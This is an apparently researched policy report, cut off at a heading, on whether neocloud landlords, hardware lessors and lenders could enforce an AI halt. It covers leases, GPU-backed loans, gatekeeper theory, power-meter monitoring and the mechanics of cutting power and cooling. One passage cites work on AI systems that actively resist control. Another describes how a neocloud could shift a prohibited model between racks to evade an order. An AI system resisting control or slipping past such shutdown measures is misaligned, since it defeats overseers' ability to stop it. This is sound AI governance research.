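# Whether landlords, hardware lessors and lenders could enforce an AI halt on neoclouds

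## What neoclouds are and whom they depend on

A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and NVIDIA makes most of them. *Neocloud providers becoming a force in AI cloud market* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Gartner's analysts use the word for cloud providers that exist specifically for AI and other heavy computation. Hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google instead run general-purpose clouds, which offer AI chips alongside storage, databases and many other services. The largest neocloud is CoreWeave, an American company listed on Nasdaq.

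What a neocloud sells is computing time. A small customer can rent a few chips by the hour. In the large deals an AI developer or a hyperscaler reserves thousands of linked chips for several years, and according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*, a survey of the industry from mid-2026, the biggest orders cover about 100,000 GPUs. Many buyers want "bare metal", meaning whole machines with no added software. Burch and Margulies (2026), in *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won’t Survive The AI Boom*, call it the most popular way to buy. (Margulies runs a company that arranges GPU finance, so the pair know the small end of the market well and also have something to sell to it.)

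Neoclouds own rather little of the infrastructure they use. Most lease their buildings, either lease their chips or borrow against them, and need the chip vendor's software to run them. They therefore depend on landlords, hardware lessors, lenders and chip vendors, which this report calls upstream parties. An AI halt here means an ordered or agreed stop to specified AI training or inference (the running of finished models) across many operators, for a limited time or until further notice. If a government, or a body the industry had agreed to obey, wanted a halt, upstream parties might be able to impose it on neoclouds that would not stop by themselves. Whether they could depends first on who owns the assets that neoclouds use.

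### How one cluster comes together

CoreWeave has a large group of clusters, which are sets of servers wired together to share one job, in Ellendale, North Dakota. The campus belongs to Applied Digital, one of several companies that moved from bitcoin mining into renting out data centers. CoreWeave signed two leases of about 15 years there in May 2025. A third followed in August for another 150 megawatts (MW) of capacity, which the industry measures as the electrical power a data center can deliver to computers. Applied Digital (2025) announced that CoreWeave had now leased all 400 MW of the campus, for about $11 billion in expected rent. At another leased site, in Denton, Texas, CoreWeave runs more than 50,000 GPUs on roughly 130 MW. At the same density, Ellendale would hold about 150,000 GPUs.

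Applied Digital provides a form of colocation, which means supplying space, power, cooling and physical security for computers that belong to someone else. Landlords vary in how much of this they provide. *Financing the Data Center Boom* (Kohli, Solomakhina and colleagues, 2026) describes the leanest version, the powered shell, in which the tenant gets a building with an electricity supply and brings its own servers and processors. Measured AI found that tenants' rent covered three different arrangements. At Ward County, Texas, the neocloud Nscale takes a powered shell and pays for the interior itself. The landlord Core Scientific builds the data center at its sites, while CoreWeave funds the work and recovers the money through credits against its monthly fees. Fluidstack's landlords build and pay for the finished facility. A landlord that runs the cooling plant and backup generators can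 switch off more than one that supplies only a building and a substation.

Neoclouds' legal rights to the space they occupy also vary. A lease gives the tenant possession of a defined space for a fixed term and a legal interest in the property. A license to occupy only permits the tenant to keep equipment there, while the owner retains possession. CoreWeave holds leases at Ellendale but pays Core Scientific license fees, and Nscale occupies 40 MW in Madison, North Carolina, under a ten-year license worth about $865 million. People in the industry often call both leases.

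The chips cost more than the building. Kohli and colleagues put an AI data center at $8 million to $14 million per megawatt for the shell alone, and at $21 million to $31 million with GPUs and servers inside. Few neoclouds have that much cash, so they take out GPU-backed loans, which are secured by the chips and, usually, the customer contracts that those chips serve. The borrower is normally a borrowing subsidiary (lawyers call it a special purpose vehicle), a separate company that the neocloud sets up to hold the chips, the customer contract and the debt of one financing. CoreWeave has a numbered series of them, with names like CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. IV, LLC. Other firms have copied the pattern. Lambda (2026) announced a $926 million loan in August, secured by one set of GPU servers and the cash they bring in.

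Neoclouds repay their debt with the money from customer contracts. Under the usual "take-or-pay" terms, the customer commits to a fixed amount of capacity and owes the price whether or not it uses the machines. CoreWeave's contracts ran for about five years on average at the end of 2025. As Lockwood explains in notes on the company, the customer's payments pay off the loan by the time the contract ends. CoreWeave has begun to loosen this match between loans and contracts. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) describes a loan from August without customer contracts that last until it matures. The customer's payments also depend on the neocloud delivering the service and keeping it available, so machines switched off in a halt may earn nothing.

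At Ellendale these pieces came together in March 2026. CoreWeave refinanced its debt for the site, the new debt earned an A3 credit rating, and Applied Digital then rearranged the leases for the first 250 MW so that a CoreWeave subsidiary took over specific data halls, according to The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Modifies Ellendale Data Center Leases Following CoreWeave Credit Upgrade*. In the same month CoreWeave closed an $8.5 billion loan with the same rating, the subject of Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026). The two are very probably the same debt. The customer behind the $8.5 billion loan is Meta, as Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, report. On that reading, ownership of the first 250 MW looked like this in the spring of 2026:

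- Applied Digital owned the buildings, through subsidiaries.
- CoreWeave and one of its subsidiaries held the right to occupy the data halls.
- A CoreWeave borrowing subsidiary owned the chips and servers.
- The lenders had a claim on the hardware and on the customer contract, to enforce if the borrower defaulted.
- Meta had bought the computing time.
- NVIDIA owned none of this, but had designed the chips and wrote the software that runs them.

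Some neoclouds lease hardware instead of borrowing to buy it. Another company owns the chips or servers, and the neocloud pays rent for them. CoreWeave leases some of its equipment. A much larger leasing arrangement began in mid-2026, when a platform backed by Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone started to buy Google's TPU chips with about $35 billion of debt. A special-purpose company owns the chips and leases them to the AI developer Anthropic, and they are installed in data centers operated by the neocloud Fluidstack. Fluidstack doesn't own the chips or, in most cases, the building, and the lessor's contract is with Fluidstack's customer, Anthropic.

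Lenders, customers and landlords all prefer not to sign first. According to Nishball and colleagues, lenders want a contract with a creditworthy customer, customers want proof that the neocloud can pay deposits on equipment, and landlords want to see both a customer and a lender. Any of them can therefore block a planned cluster by refusing to sign. Once the cluster is running, the contracts bind the landlord and the lenders too.

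### Who owns the buildings and the chips

CoreWeave is the clearest large-scale example of a neocloud's dependence on other companies. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists 43 data centers at the end of 2025 and states, "we lease all of our data centers". By the end of March 2026 it reported 49, essentially all of them leased. It has since grown quickly, to 1.5 gigawatts (GW, or 1,500 MW) of active power by the middle of the year, according to CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand*. The first exception to leasing is a data center of its own that CoreWeave is developing through a joint venture in Kenilworth, New Jersey. At the time of the annual report, all of its GPUs came from NVIDIA because its customers' contracts required it.

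Fluidstack has relied more heavily on renting. It had five US sites with about 1.4 GW under contract and owned none of the buildings, and Google guaranteed the rent at all five. In July 2026, Fluidstack bought out its partner in the joint venture that built the data center at Abernathy, Texas, so it now owns its landlord there, though a third company owns the land.

The table covers seven firms in 2026. The details come from Measured AI, except for the figure for IREN's hardware order and those taken from CoreWeave's filings and Lambda's announcement.

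| Firm | Buildings | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Leases or licenses nearly all; first self-build under way | Borrowing subsidiaries own many and pledge them to lenders; some equipment on lease |
| Fluidstack | Rents four US sites; owns the landlord company at a fifth | Google TPUs at some sites; a separate company leases some to Anthropic |
| Lambda | Rents space, under 100 MW in all | Pledged GPU servers for a $926 million loan |
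| Nscale | Rents in Texas and North Carolina; owns a West Virginia campus not yet in service | About 104,000 NVIDIA GPUs planned for Texas, to serve Microsoft |
| Nebius | Rents its main US site in New Jersey; building on land it owns in Missouri | Took its first loan against GPUs in July 2026 |
| Crusoe | Builds campuses and power plants; kept 7.7% of the first one at Abilene, Texas | Oracle, the tenant, supplies the chips at Abilene |
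| IREN | Former bitcoin miner with its own powered sites | Buying $5.8 billion of hardware from Dell for 200 MW |

Firms known for owning their sites own less than that reputation suggests, at least for now. Crusoe sold 92.3% of the Abilene joint venture to an arm of the investment firm Blue Owl in 2024. Oracle rents the campus and supplies its chips, so Crusoe is closer to a builder than a neocloud there. Nebius serves its largest Microsoft contract from a building that a developer owns. Measured AI notes that the gigawatt-scale campuses Nebius and Nscale own will not get their first power until 2027 or later, and that nearly every floor in operation today is rented. Landlords' leverage over the large firms is therefore probably near its peak.

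IREN has no landlord that could enforce a halt, because it sells computing from sites it controls. Fluidstack is among its customers. More companies may do the same as IREN. *Why colos are moving up the stack into bare metal and GPUaaS* (Margulies, Telecom Ramblings, 2026) describes colocation companies and former miners that have begun to buy GPUs and compete with their own tenants. These companies still need a chip vendor and usually a lender.

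### How many neoclouds there are

The circulating figure of more than 200 neoclouds comes from an online remark by Elon Musk on October 25, 2026, reported in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026). Musk gave no list or method. He was arguing that most of these companies would fail or merge, and his own company SpaceX had just borrowed $40 billion to buy GPUs. The number is plausible as an order of magnitude, but nobody seems to have published a census.

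Measured AI estimates that neoclouds together took in about $12 billion a quarter in mid-2026, and that just six of them earned the vast majority of it: CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale, Crusoe, Lambda and Fluidstack. CoreWeave alone had revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). That would be between a quarter and a third of the total.

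It is much less clear how much of the world's AI computing capacity this represents. The closest figure is Gartner's forecast that neoclouds will have 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030, but it measures sales. It is also hard to reconcile with the other estimates. A fifth of that market is about $53 billion a year, while Measured AI puts neoclouds at an annual rate of $48 billion already and forecasts $300 billion by 2030, so the two almost certainly measure different things. A share of cloud sales also excludes the chips that hyperscalers and AI developers own and use themselves, so the 20% doesn't measure the portion of AI computing that a halt on neoclouds would reach.

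Burch and Margulies describe a barbell-shaped market, with a few leaders at one end, many small newcomers at the other and hardly any mid-sized firms. The newcomers include former bitcoin miners, property companies, the shoemaker Allbirds, a whiskey importer and a television production company. They look for pockets of electricity too small to interest a hyperscaler, such as 2 MW at a waste-to-energy plant, and some put their servers in shipping containers. Colocation space in the United States and Canada is almost fully booked, which pushes them further toward such unusual sites. At Denton's density, 2 MW supports fewer than 800 GPUs, which is far too few to train a leading model but enough to run existing ones for many users.

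Small operators are hard to reach individually because no full list of them exists, their sites are scattered, and their contracts with landlords and lenders are rarely public. New ones can appear within months, since a newcomer can order NVIDIA's latest servers with a deposit of 10% to 20% and receive them in 8 to 16 weeks. Some small operators rent their machines to larger neoclouds, which resell the computing time under their own names, so customers may not know whose chips they are using.

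The number of neoclouds may fall. Gibson (2026) reports in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* that analysts at GlobalData expect neoclouds without strong financial backing to merge or find a buyer. Lambda and Nscale are preparing to go public, which should reveal more of their contracts, but this will help mainly with the firms that are already easiest to find.

### What it means to halt a cluster

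An AI halt targets particular kinds of computation, but few of the actions an upstream party can take against a neocloud are that selective. Five acts are easy to confuse, though they would have very different results at a site like Ellendale.

Stopping a workload means ending a particular training run, or shutting down the service that runs a particular model, while the machines stay on. A halt order would call for this. The customer and the neocloud have the controls. CoreWeave has software that schedules jobs and monitors the hardware, but a neocloud that rents out bare metal may know little about what its customer is running, and a landlord or lender would normally know less.

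Cutting power stops everything in the data hall, including work unrelated to AI. That might not matter much if the hall has a single customer, but in a shared colocation building it could shut down a hospital's servers along with the model. In its *2025 Annual Report*, CoreWeave warned investors that, depending on the lease, it may not control the generators and fuel tanks in its buildings and could need the landlord's help to restore power after an outage. That dependence would also matter if the power were cut deliberately.

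A disabled chip stays in its rack with power but cannot do useful work. Disabling it would require using its built-in software or a license it needs to function. Of the five acts, only disabling could in principle single out AI hardware from a distance, and it depends on technical features that a given chip may lack.

Repossession changes who holds the hardware. A lessor or lender might remove the servers, which would interrupt the work, but the same chips could be running somewhere else a few weeks later. It might also leave the servers where they are. Burch and Margulies describe lenders taking control of the borrowing subsidiary after a default to collect the customer's payments, which requires the cluster to keep running. A lender could repossess all of CoreWeave's chips at Ellendale without interrupting Meta's work.

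Cutting off money works most slowly, because a cluster with its chips installed and a customer who pays every month can run for years without another loan. CoreWeave draws its large loans in stages as it installs equipment, so if a lender stopped paying out, later halls would stay empty while earlier ones kept running. That could still severely limit growth. CoreWeave had about $132.5 billion of contracted business still to deliver in the autumn of 2026, and Martina Raveni of GlobalData warns that neoclouds may be unable to deliver such backlogs if lenders pull back.

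## What an upstream party needs in order to enforce a halt

The case for enforcing a halt through landlords, hardware lessors, lenders and chip vendors rests on six premises:

1. Neoclouds cannot run without these parties.
2. There are fewer of these parties than there are neoclouds.
3. They have the physical or technical means to stop the machines.
4. They have the legal right to stop them.
5. They can act within hours or days.
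6. They would choose to act, or someone could make them.

Dependence, numbers and means are questions of fact, while the right to stop the machines is a question of law, mostly contract law. Speed depends on both fact and law, since a circuit breaker opens in an instant but a lease may require the landlord to give notice and wait. Whether a party would choose to act depends on its incentives, and whether someone could force it to act is again a question of law.

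All six conditions must hold for the same party at the same site. If the landlord can shut the site down but has no right to do so, and the lender has rights but no physical control, neither can enforce a halt alone. A neocloud also depends on some parties more than others. It needs its landlord's power and cooling constantly, but a lender that has already paid out has much less left to withhold.

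None of the premises requires the upstream party to know what the machines are doing. A halt on everything in a building doesn't need that knowledge, but a halt on specified workloads needs someone to tell them apart from the others, and upstream parties are badly placed to do that.

### When the law can make a third party enforce a rule

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they could prevent but did not themselves commit. A gatekeeper in this sense is a private party that can disrupt misconduct by withholding its cooperation, as an accountant can by refusing to sign a company's accounts. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions that Kraakman set for using one:

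- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer deters it.
- Private incentives to stop it are missing or too weak.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties.

Direct penalties would probably work on the largest neoclouds. CoreWeave has known sites and a lot to lose, so a government with the power to order a halt could give that order to CoreWeave directly. Landlords and lenders would matter more for operators that have little to lose from a fine, or that regulators cannot find. But the landlords and lenders of those operators are also the hardest to find, and a newcomer that buys a few racks of servers with its own cash has no lender.

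Private incentives are too weak to make upstream parties enforce a halt. A landlord that stops its tenant risks its own rent, and a lender risks its repayments. It would be hard to assume that a landlord with a single tenant has enough market incentive to police it without liability, as courts and legislatures once assumed of online platforms (Spier and Van Loo, 2025, *Foundations for Platform Liability*). These weak incentives make a voluntary halt unlikely and strengthen the case for a legal duty. Lenders do have one motive to help, because if a halt already bound the borrower, fines for ignoring it would come out of the cash that repays the loan.

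Landlords could enforce a halt much more reliably than lenders. A landlord that runs the power and cooling can shut down a data hall even if the tenant objects, and a tenant with thousands of servers can't quickly move them while colocation space is so scarce. Over several years, though, the tenant has other options, such as moving to its own site. Zittrain describes a similar escape in file sharing. The US Supreme Court ruled against the company Grokster in 2005, but the ruling had no practical effect on the use of file-sharing software because the newest programs had no central service for a court to shut down. A lender can't switch anything off, and after a default it usually wants the cluster to keep earning revenue.

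An upstream party must be able to detect violations to enforce a halt, and neither landlords nor lenders can. Kraakman distinguished several roles for gatekeepers, including the bouncer, who turns people away on simple grounds, and the chaperone, who knows a client well enough to monitor and influence its conduct. A landlord could act as a bouncer by refusing any tenant on a government list. A lender is closer to a chaperone, since it deals with the borrower for years and has usually taken the main customer contract as security. But a lender's knowledge is financial, and a borrower can make its payments on time while its hardware is used for a prohibited training run.

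The law can even discourage a gatekeeper from monitoring. In 1995 a New York court held the online service Prodigy to a publisher's strict standard for a defamatory post because Prodigy screened its users' messages. CompuServe had won a similar case in 1991, when the court believed it did no screening. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision a year later. A landlord whose liability depended on what it knew would have the same reason not to install better meters. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes how regulators in other industries avoid this problem by requiring firms to reserve a right to inspect their business partners, and to pressure or punish those that break the rules. Van Loo also warns that a badly designed duty of this kind gives firms unaccountable power.

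### What a compute provider can see, and what its landlord cannot

The best-developed proposal for intermediaries in AI regulation concerns the companies that sell computing time. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) would have these "compute providers" secure their customers' models against theft, record how much computing each customer uses, verify what customers report to regulators, and enforce rules by limiting or cutting off access. The proposal covers only customers whose use is large enough to develop or deploy the most advanced models. It fits neoclouds well, and the paper's research into the data that providers collect included the privacy policies of CoreWeave, Fluidstack and Lambda.

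They judged it highly feasible to cut off a customer's account, which providers already do. A provider could not cut off a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, which providers normally promise not to do. Without looking at either, a provider can often still infer the type of work. A large training run uses many chips at a fairly constant rate, with a regular pattern of traffic between machines and little traffic to the outside. Researchers using records from an MIT computing cluster trained software that identified, with 95% accuracy, which of ten kinds of AI model was running. Other classifiers for high-performance computing in general did about as well using only power draw.

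Heim and colleagues define compute providers as entities that "own and operate data centers". At a typical neocloud site, one company owns the data center and another, the neocloud, operates it. Only the neocloud has the records the proposal relies on. The table starts with the kinds of data the team found that compute providers hold, and adds what a landlord and a lender would normally have under the arrangements described earlier.

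| Information | Neocloud | Landlord | Lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Yes | Often not | Yes, where the loan rests on a customer contract |
| How many chips the customer rents, and for how long | Yes, for billing | A rough estimate from power and floor space | Yes, for chips pledged to it |
| Power use | Yes | Yes, for the hall and perhaps each rack | Only if the borrower reports it |
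| Traffic between machines | Yes | No, unless it runs the network | No |
| How hard each chip is working | Some do | No | No |
| Code and data | No | No | No |

A landlord's best evidence is therefore the electricity meter. It gives an upper limit on how much computing a tenant could have done, which may be enough to rule out a very large training run at a small site. Classifiers based on power draw have worked well enough to suggest that meter data could sometimes reveal more. But researchers mostly tested them on jobs they had set up themselves, on a few types of machine, and a customer with something to hide can alter the pattern of power draw, though this slows the work somewhat. Resale makes it harder to trace who is using the machines, because even the operator may not know the final customer, and its landlord is one step further away.

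An upstream party would need more than the ability to see a violation. Heim and colleagues concluded that the US government would need new legal authority before compute providers could effectively halt training runs on its behalf. Their proposal built on a 2023 executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

### What a halt requires

Research on how to carry out a halt has concentrated on governments and hardware. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list the tools a coordinated halt might use and rate how ready each one is. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt. Authorities would need to know where the chips are, monitor or restrict how they are used, and keep dangerous models from spreading to people outside the authorities' control. Depending on the danger,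 they might have to restrict training, further training of finished models, or inference.

The cruder tools have higher ratings. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers and restricting chips at the data-center level, for instance with kill-switches, are all rated "high", meaning that no technical hurdle remains. Restrictions built into the chips or imposed through software are rated "low". Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system in an emergency if it is confined to data centers. They don't discuss landlords, lessors or lenders, so they leave open who would operate a kill-switch in a building that the neocloud rents.

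The same three researchers and a fourth colleague have also drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. These limits are low enough to matter for the smallest neoclouds. A 2 MW site with about 770 chips no faster than the H100 could reach 10²⁴ operations in a little over six weeks, at the 34% utilization Heim and colleagues assume in a similar calculation. Intelligence agencies, police and inspectors would find and monitor the chips. The paper's list of steps that governments could take now includes arrangements like those in *Governing Through the Cloud*,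 which again rely on the compute provider.

Their treaty would keep existing, safe AI applications running, so inspectors would first determine whether chips are training new models or running old ones. An upstream party enforcing such a treaty would also need to be able to tell the difference. It could manage without that ability in the scenario that Barnett and colleagues call a "last-minute wake-up", in which governments act only after serious harm and may shut chips off completely.

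Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, draws a related distinction between accidents and AI systems that actively resist control. Accidents call for circuit breakers that are installed in advance, trip automatically and are easy to reset. Resistance calls for deliberate steps that stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. The middle level of response includes shutting down particular clusters or cloud regions. Gruetzemacher notes that this depends on the authorities being able to reach and control the infrastructure. They might reach it through upstream parties, though neither this plan nor the draft treaty seems to give those parties a role of their own.

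### A hospital and a prohibited model in one hall

Suppose a neocloud serves two customers from one rented hall. A hospital group runs a model that reads medical scans, and an AI developer runs a model that a halt order prohibits. The landlord can cut power to the hall, but its meter shows only the hall's total power use. The landlord can stop the prohibited model only by shutting down the hospital group's model too.

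Reducing the power instead of cutting it would not reliably stop the developer's model. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) reports tests in which a cluster reduced its consumption by about 30% within 40 seconds of a surprise request, and further tests in which it achieved a 40% reduction in about a minute while its critical jobs kept running. Software inside the cluster selected which jobs to slow down based on their priority labels. A landlord that demanded 40% less power would leave that selection to the neocloud, and the developer's model would keep running if it had the higher priority.

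A power meter on every rack would help the landlord spot a prohibited training run, because training draws power steadily while the hospital's demand rises and falls with its patients. It would help much less if the developer were running a finished model, since both customers would then be doing inference and the difference would be in code and data the landlord can't see.

Even a good classifier would make many mistakes. If 10 of 1,000 separately metered workloads were prohibited, a classifier that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would flag nine or ten of the prohibited workloads and about 50 of the others. Roughly five of every six power cuts would then hit the wrong customer. Heim and colleagues thought a 5% error rate might be too high even for reports to a regulator, and a mistaken power cut to a hospital would be much harder to undo than a mistaken report.

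A landlord could easily carry out an order that lists the racks to switch off. It would need only a separate breaker for each rack, but someone else, perhaps an inspector or the neocloud itself, would have to identify the racks. This works while the neocloud cooperates, but a cooperative neocloud could stop the job without the landlord's help. A neocloud that wanted to evade the order could use its scheduling software to move the prohibited model to other racks in the hall, including those running the hospital's model. The landlord would then have to cut power to the whole hall, so any authority that planned to rely on landlords would have to arrange beforehand for the hospital's model to run somewhere else.

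## How data-center landlords could cut off a tenant

Neoclouds get space from landlords in two main ways. In a wholesale deal, a single tenant takes a whole data hall or building for many years, on terms that both sides' lawyers negotiate. In retail colocation, many customers share a hall, each with a few cabinets or a locked cage, and most accept the provider's standard terms. Landlords have similar physical controls in both cases but very different legal rights. A retail provider can usually cut off a small operator much more easily than a wholesale landlord can cut off CoreWeave.

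### What a landlord can switch off

To shut down a data hall, a landlord has to cut both the utility feed and the backup power, or open the breakers between the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) and the racks. Staff who can reach those breakers can shut down a hall within minutes. Opening only the breaker on the utility feed takes seconds but leaves the servers running, because the UPS batteries take over at once. The batteries usually last a few minutes, which gives the diesel generators time to start, and the generators can often run for a day or more on fuel stored at the site. Some halls also have an emergency power-off control, intended for fires, which cuts all power at once.

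Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, includes a redacted copy of the lease for CoreWeave's 150 MW building at Ellendale. Under it, the landlord maintains the UPS, the backup power, the power distribution units that serve the halls, the liquid-cooling systems and the electronic locks. The landlord's staff therefore work on nearly everything between the substation and the servers.

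Cooling is the most dangerous service to stop first. Each of the building's six halls can supply 25 MW to CoreWeave's equipment, and nearly all of that becomes heat. If a hall's cooling loop held, say, 100 tonnes of water and the chillers stopped while the pumps kept running, the water would warm by about 3.6°C a minute. If the pumps stopped too, the small amount of liquid next to each chip would overheat within seconds. Modern chips slow down and then switch themselves off when they get too hot, so a disorderly shutdown is more likely than melted hardware. The heat could still damage other components, and the landlord could not reliably predict which.

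If the landlord cuts the power first, the chips stop producing heat almost immediately. The tenant loses any unsaved work, which for a training run usually means the computation since the last checkpoint. In a cluster with tens of thousands of chips, some power supplies and network parts will probably fail to restart. During a long shutdown, still coolant can corrode metal or grow bacteria, and the pipes of an unheated building might freeze in a North Dakota winter. The safest method requires the tenant to save its work and shut down the servers. The landlord then keeps the coolant moving until the servers are cool, before anyone opens the breakers.

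A landlord can also disconnect the network by unplugging cross-connects, the cables that link a customer's equipment to telecom carriers or to other customers. At Ellendale, the links to carriers must run through two "meet-me rooms", and CoreWeave has to order them through the landlord. Unplugging the cables takes minutes, harms no hardware and is easy to reverse. It would stop inference for outside users but might not stop a training run, which exchanges little data with the outside world and could continue for some time without its operators.

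A landlord that locks the doors keeps out the technicians who replace failed parts and prevents the tenant from moving its servers elsewhere. The lockout alone would not shut down the servers, because neoclouds run them remotely.

A retail provider can cut power quite precisely. Switch, an American data-center company, says in its *Acceptable Use Policy* that each circuit may power only the cabinet it belongs to. It could therefore shut off one customer's circuits and leave the neighboring cabinets running. A retail provider can't stop the cooling for one customer, however, without overheating everyone else's equipment.

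### CoreWeave's lease at Ellendale

APLD ELN-02 C LLC, an Applied Digital subsidiary, signed the lease as landlord on August 28, 2025. North Dakota law applies. If the rent is proportional to the campus total, the building will bring in about $4 billion over roughly 15 years. Wholesale leases this detailed rarely become public, so this one is the best available evidence of what a large neocloud's landlord is allowed to do, though other landlords may have agreed to different terms.

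The permitted use allows CoreWeave to install and operate computer and communications equipment, and to put the space to "general datacenter use". The definition doesn't mention AI, so it excludes no kind of training or inference. CoreWeave must not damage the building or interfere with radio and other communication signals, but neither limit restricts what its chips compute.

Applied Digital's subsidiary also promised "quiet enjoyment", the standard promise that a landlord will not disturb its tenant. CoreWeave may use the space "without hindrance from Landlord" and enter it at any hour. The landlord further promised not to do anything, without CoreWeave's consent, that would cut off or reduce the water, electricity or other utilities it has to provide. Deliberately opening the breakers would almost certainly break both promises.

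In the same clause, the landlord promised not to take any action that would result in a law or regulation limiting use of the building as a data center. The drafters were probably thinking of zoning, but the clause, read literally, would put the landlord in breach if it successfully lobbied for an AI halt that applied to the site.

The landlord can't get around these promises by changing the house rules. It may amend them for safety, cleanliness and good order, but no change may interfere with the permitted use. Breaking a house rule can lead to default only if the rule is one of seven labeled "Critical to Operations", which are in a schedule that Applied Digital left out of the filing.

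#### When an AI halt becomes the tenant's legal duty

The most useful clause for a halt requires CoreWeave to make its use of the space comply with "Applicable Laws" at all times and at its own expense. As well as statutes, the term covers "orders and directives of any governmental authority" that has jurisdiction over the property now or gains it later. CoreWeave could therefore have a duty to its landlord to comply with a binding halt order issued years after the signing, without any change to the lease.

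The definition doesn't cover an appeal from scientists or an industry body, since that isn't a government order. A government's polite request probably isn't a directive either. CoreWeave could also argue that an agency with power over AI companies has no jurisdiction over "the Property". That argument seems weak if the order forbids certain work at named sites, but stronger if it regulates a company's models wherever they run.

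If CoreWeave ignored an order that clearly applied, it would be in breach but not yet in default. The landlord would first have to send written notice and wait through a cure period, whose length Applied Digital redacted. If CoreWeave couldn't reasonably fix the problem in that time, it could avoid default by starting to fix it and continuing diligently. A tenant that was slowly winding down a prohibited workload might never reach an event of default.

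After a default, the landlord may end the lease, claim damages and pursue any other remedy the law allows. The published text contains no express right to suspend power, whether for the tenant's AI use or for unpaid rent. Its remedies are designed to recover money or remove a tenant permanently, so they are poorly suited to a 30-day pause.

The landlord can't hold CoreWeave's chips as leverage because it waived any lien (a claim on property as security for a debt) on CoreWeave's property in the building, except one that follows a court judgment. Lenders generally want such waivers so that they have the first claim on the hardware.

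CoreWeave can also weaken the landlord's control of the electricity supply. If the utility agrees, CoreWeave may, at its "sole and absolute discretion", take over the landlord's contract with the utility or sign its own. The landlord then has no rights under that contract and may not interfere with it, so it could no longer ask the utility to stop supplying the building. But the landlord would still maintain the distribution units and the cooling, so this right protects CoreWeave's legal position but does little to limit the landlord's physical access to the switches.

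#### The parts that Applied Digital withheld

Several of the filing's many gaps matter here. Applied Digital omitted Schedule F, which covers the landlord's essential services and CoreWeave's remedies when those services stop. It redacted the definition of force majeure, which usually means events beyond a party's control that excuse it from performing. It also redacted the clause on maximum power demand, most of the landlord's rights to enter the halls, the caps on each side's liability, and one category of breach that can never become an event of default.

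Schedule F or the clause on power demand might well let the landlord interrupt power for maintenance, emergencies or excessive use. A hidden right to interrupt it because of what CoreWeave computes would be surprising. Applied Digital stated in the filing that the redacted information was not material, and that would be hard to defend if the redacted text included a way to stop CoreWeave's entire business in the building.

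### Retail colocation

A retail customer usually starts from a weaker position. The contract that Equinix, one of the largest colocation companies, uses for state and local government customers grants only a license, not a lease. A license doesn't always mean weak protection, since CoreWeave also holds licenses at some large sites. The more important difference is that retail providers' standard terms give them rights to suspend service.

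*Five Legal Provisions to Negotiate in a Colocation Agreement*, an overview by the American law firm Pillsbury, lists non-payment, safety risks, security threats and unlawful use as the usual grounds for cutting off a tenant. Of these, only unlawful use would cover a tenant that defied an AI halt, and only once the halt was legally binding. Some providers have added a much vaguer ground. Equinix's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) forbids customers to process material that is "harmful, unwanted, inappropriate, objectionable" or a threat to the public. It also covers activity that in Equinix's "sole opinion" is likely to harm the company's business, operations or reputation.

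Switch requires "strict conformance" with every applicable law and may suspend or end access, or disable cross-connects, for any violation of its policy. Digital Realty's *Acceptable Use Policy* similarly bans illegal use. Centersquare, a smaller American provider, has the most explicit terms. Its *Master Services Agreement* (2024) allows it to deny a non-paying customer access to its own equipment, cut the customer's connections or suspend its power. Centersquare can also suspend service when it learns of a violation of any law, or of activity that exposes Centersquare to liability.

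The table includes the terms of Equinix's government contract on unpaid fees and interference. Its contracts with private companies may differ.

| Provider | Grounds for suspension | Notice | Power to change the policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinix | Illegal or harmful use; likely harm to Equinix in its own opinion; unpaid fees; physical interference | None stated for policy violations; 10 days for unpaid fees; up to one hour to respond to interference | Yes, by posting a new version; the customer's agreement wins a conflict, but extra requirements don't count as a conflict |
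| Switch | Any violation of the policy, including illegal use | None stated | Yes, by posting; the policy overrides the customer's agreement |
| Digital Realty | Any violation of the policy, including illegal use | None stated | Yes, by posting and without notice; the customer's agreement wins a conflict |
| Centersquare | Illegal use; exposure to liability; misuse; repeated non-payment | None for illegal use or exposure to liability; written notice of unstated length for other misuse | Yes for the online agreement, with three days' notice |

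"Interference" in Equinix's contracts means a fire risk, another safety hazard or equipment that disturbs the building or other customers. The one-hour deadline shows how fast a provider can act when it considers a danger urgent, but running a prohibited model wouldn't trigger it. Some providers may also limit the power supply to a customer that draws too much, as 11:11 Systems (2024) can, but this wouldn't apply to an operator that stays within its allowance.

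#### Rewriting the policy during a crisis

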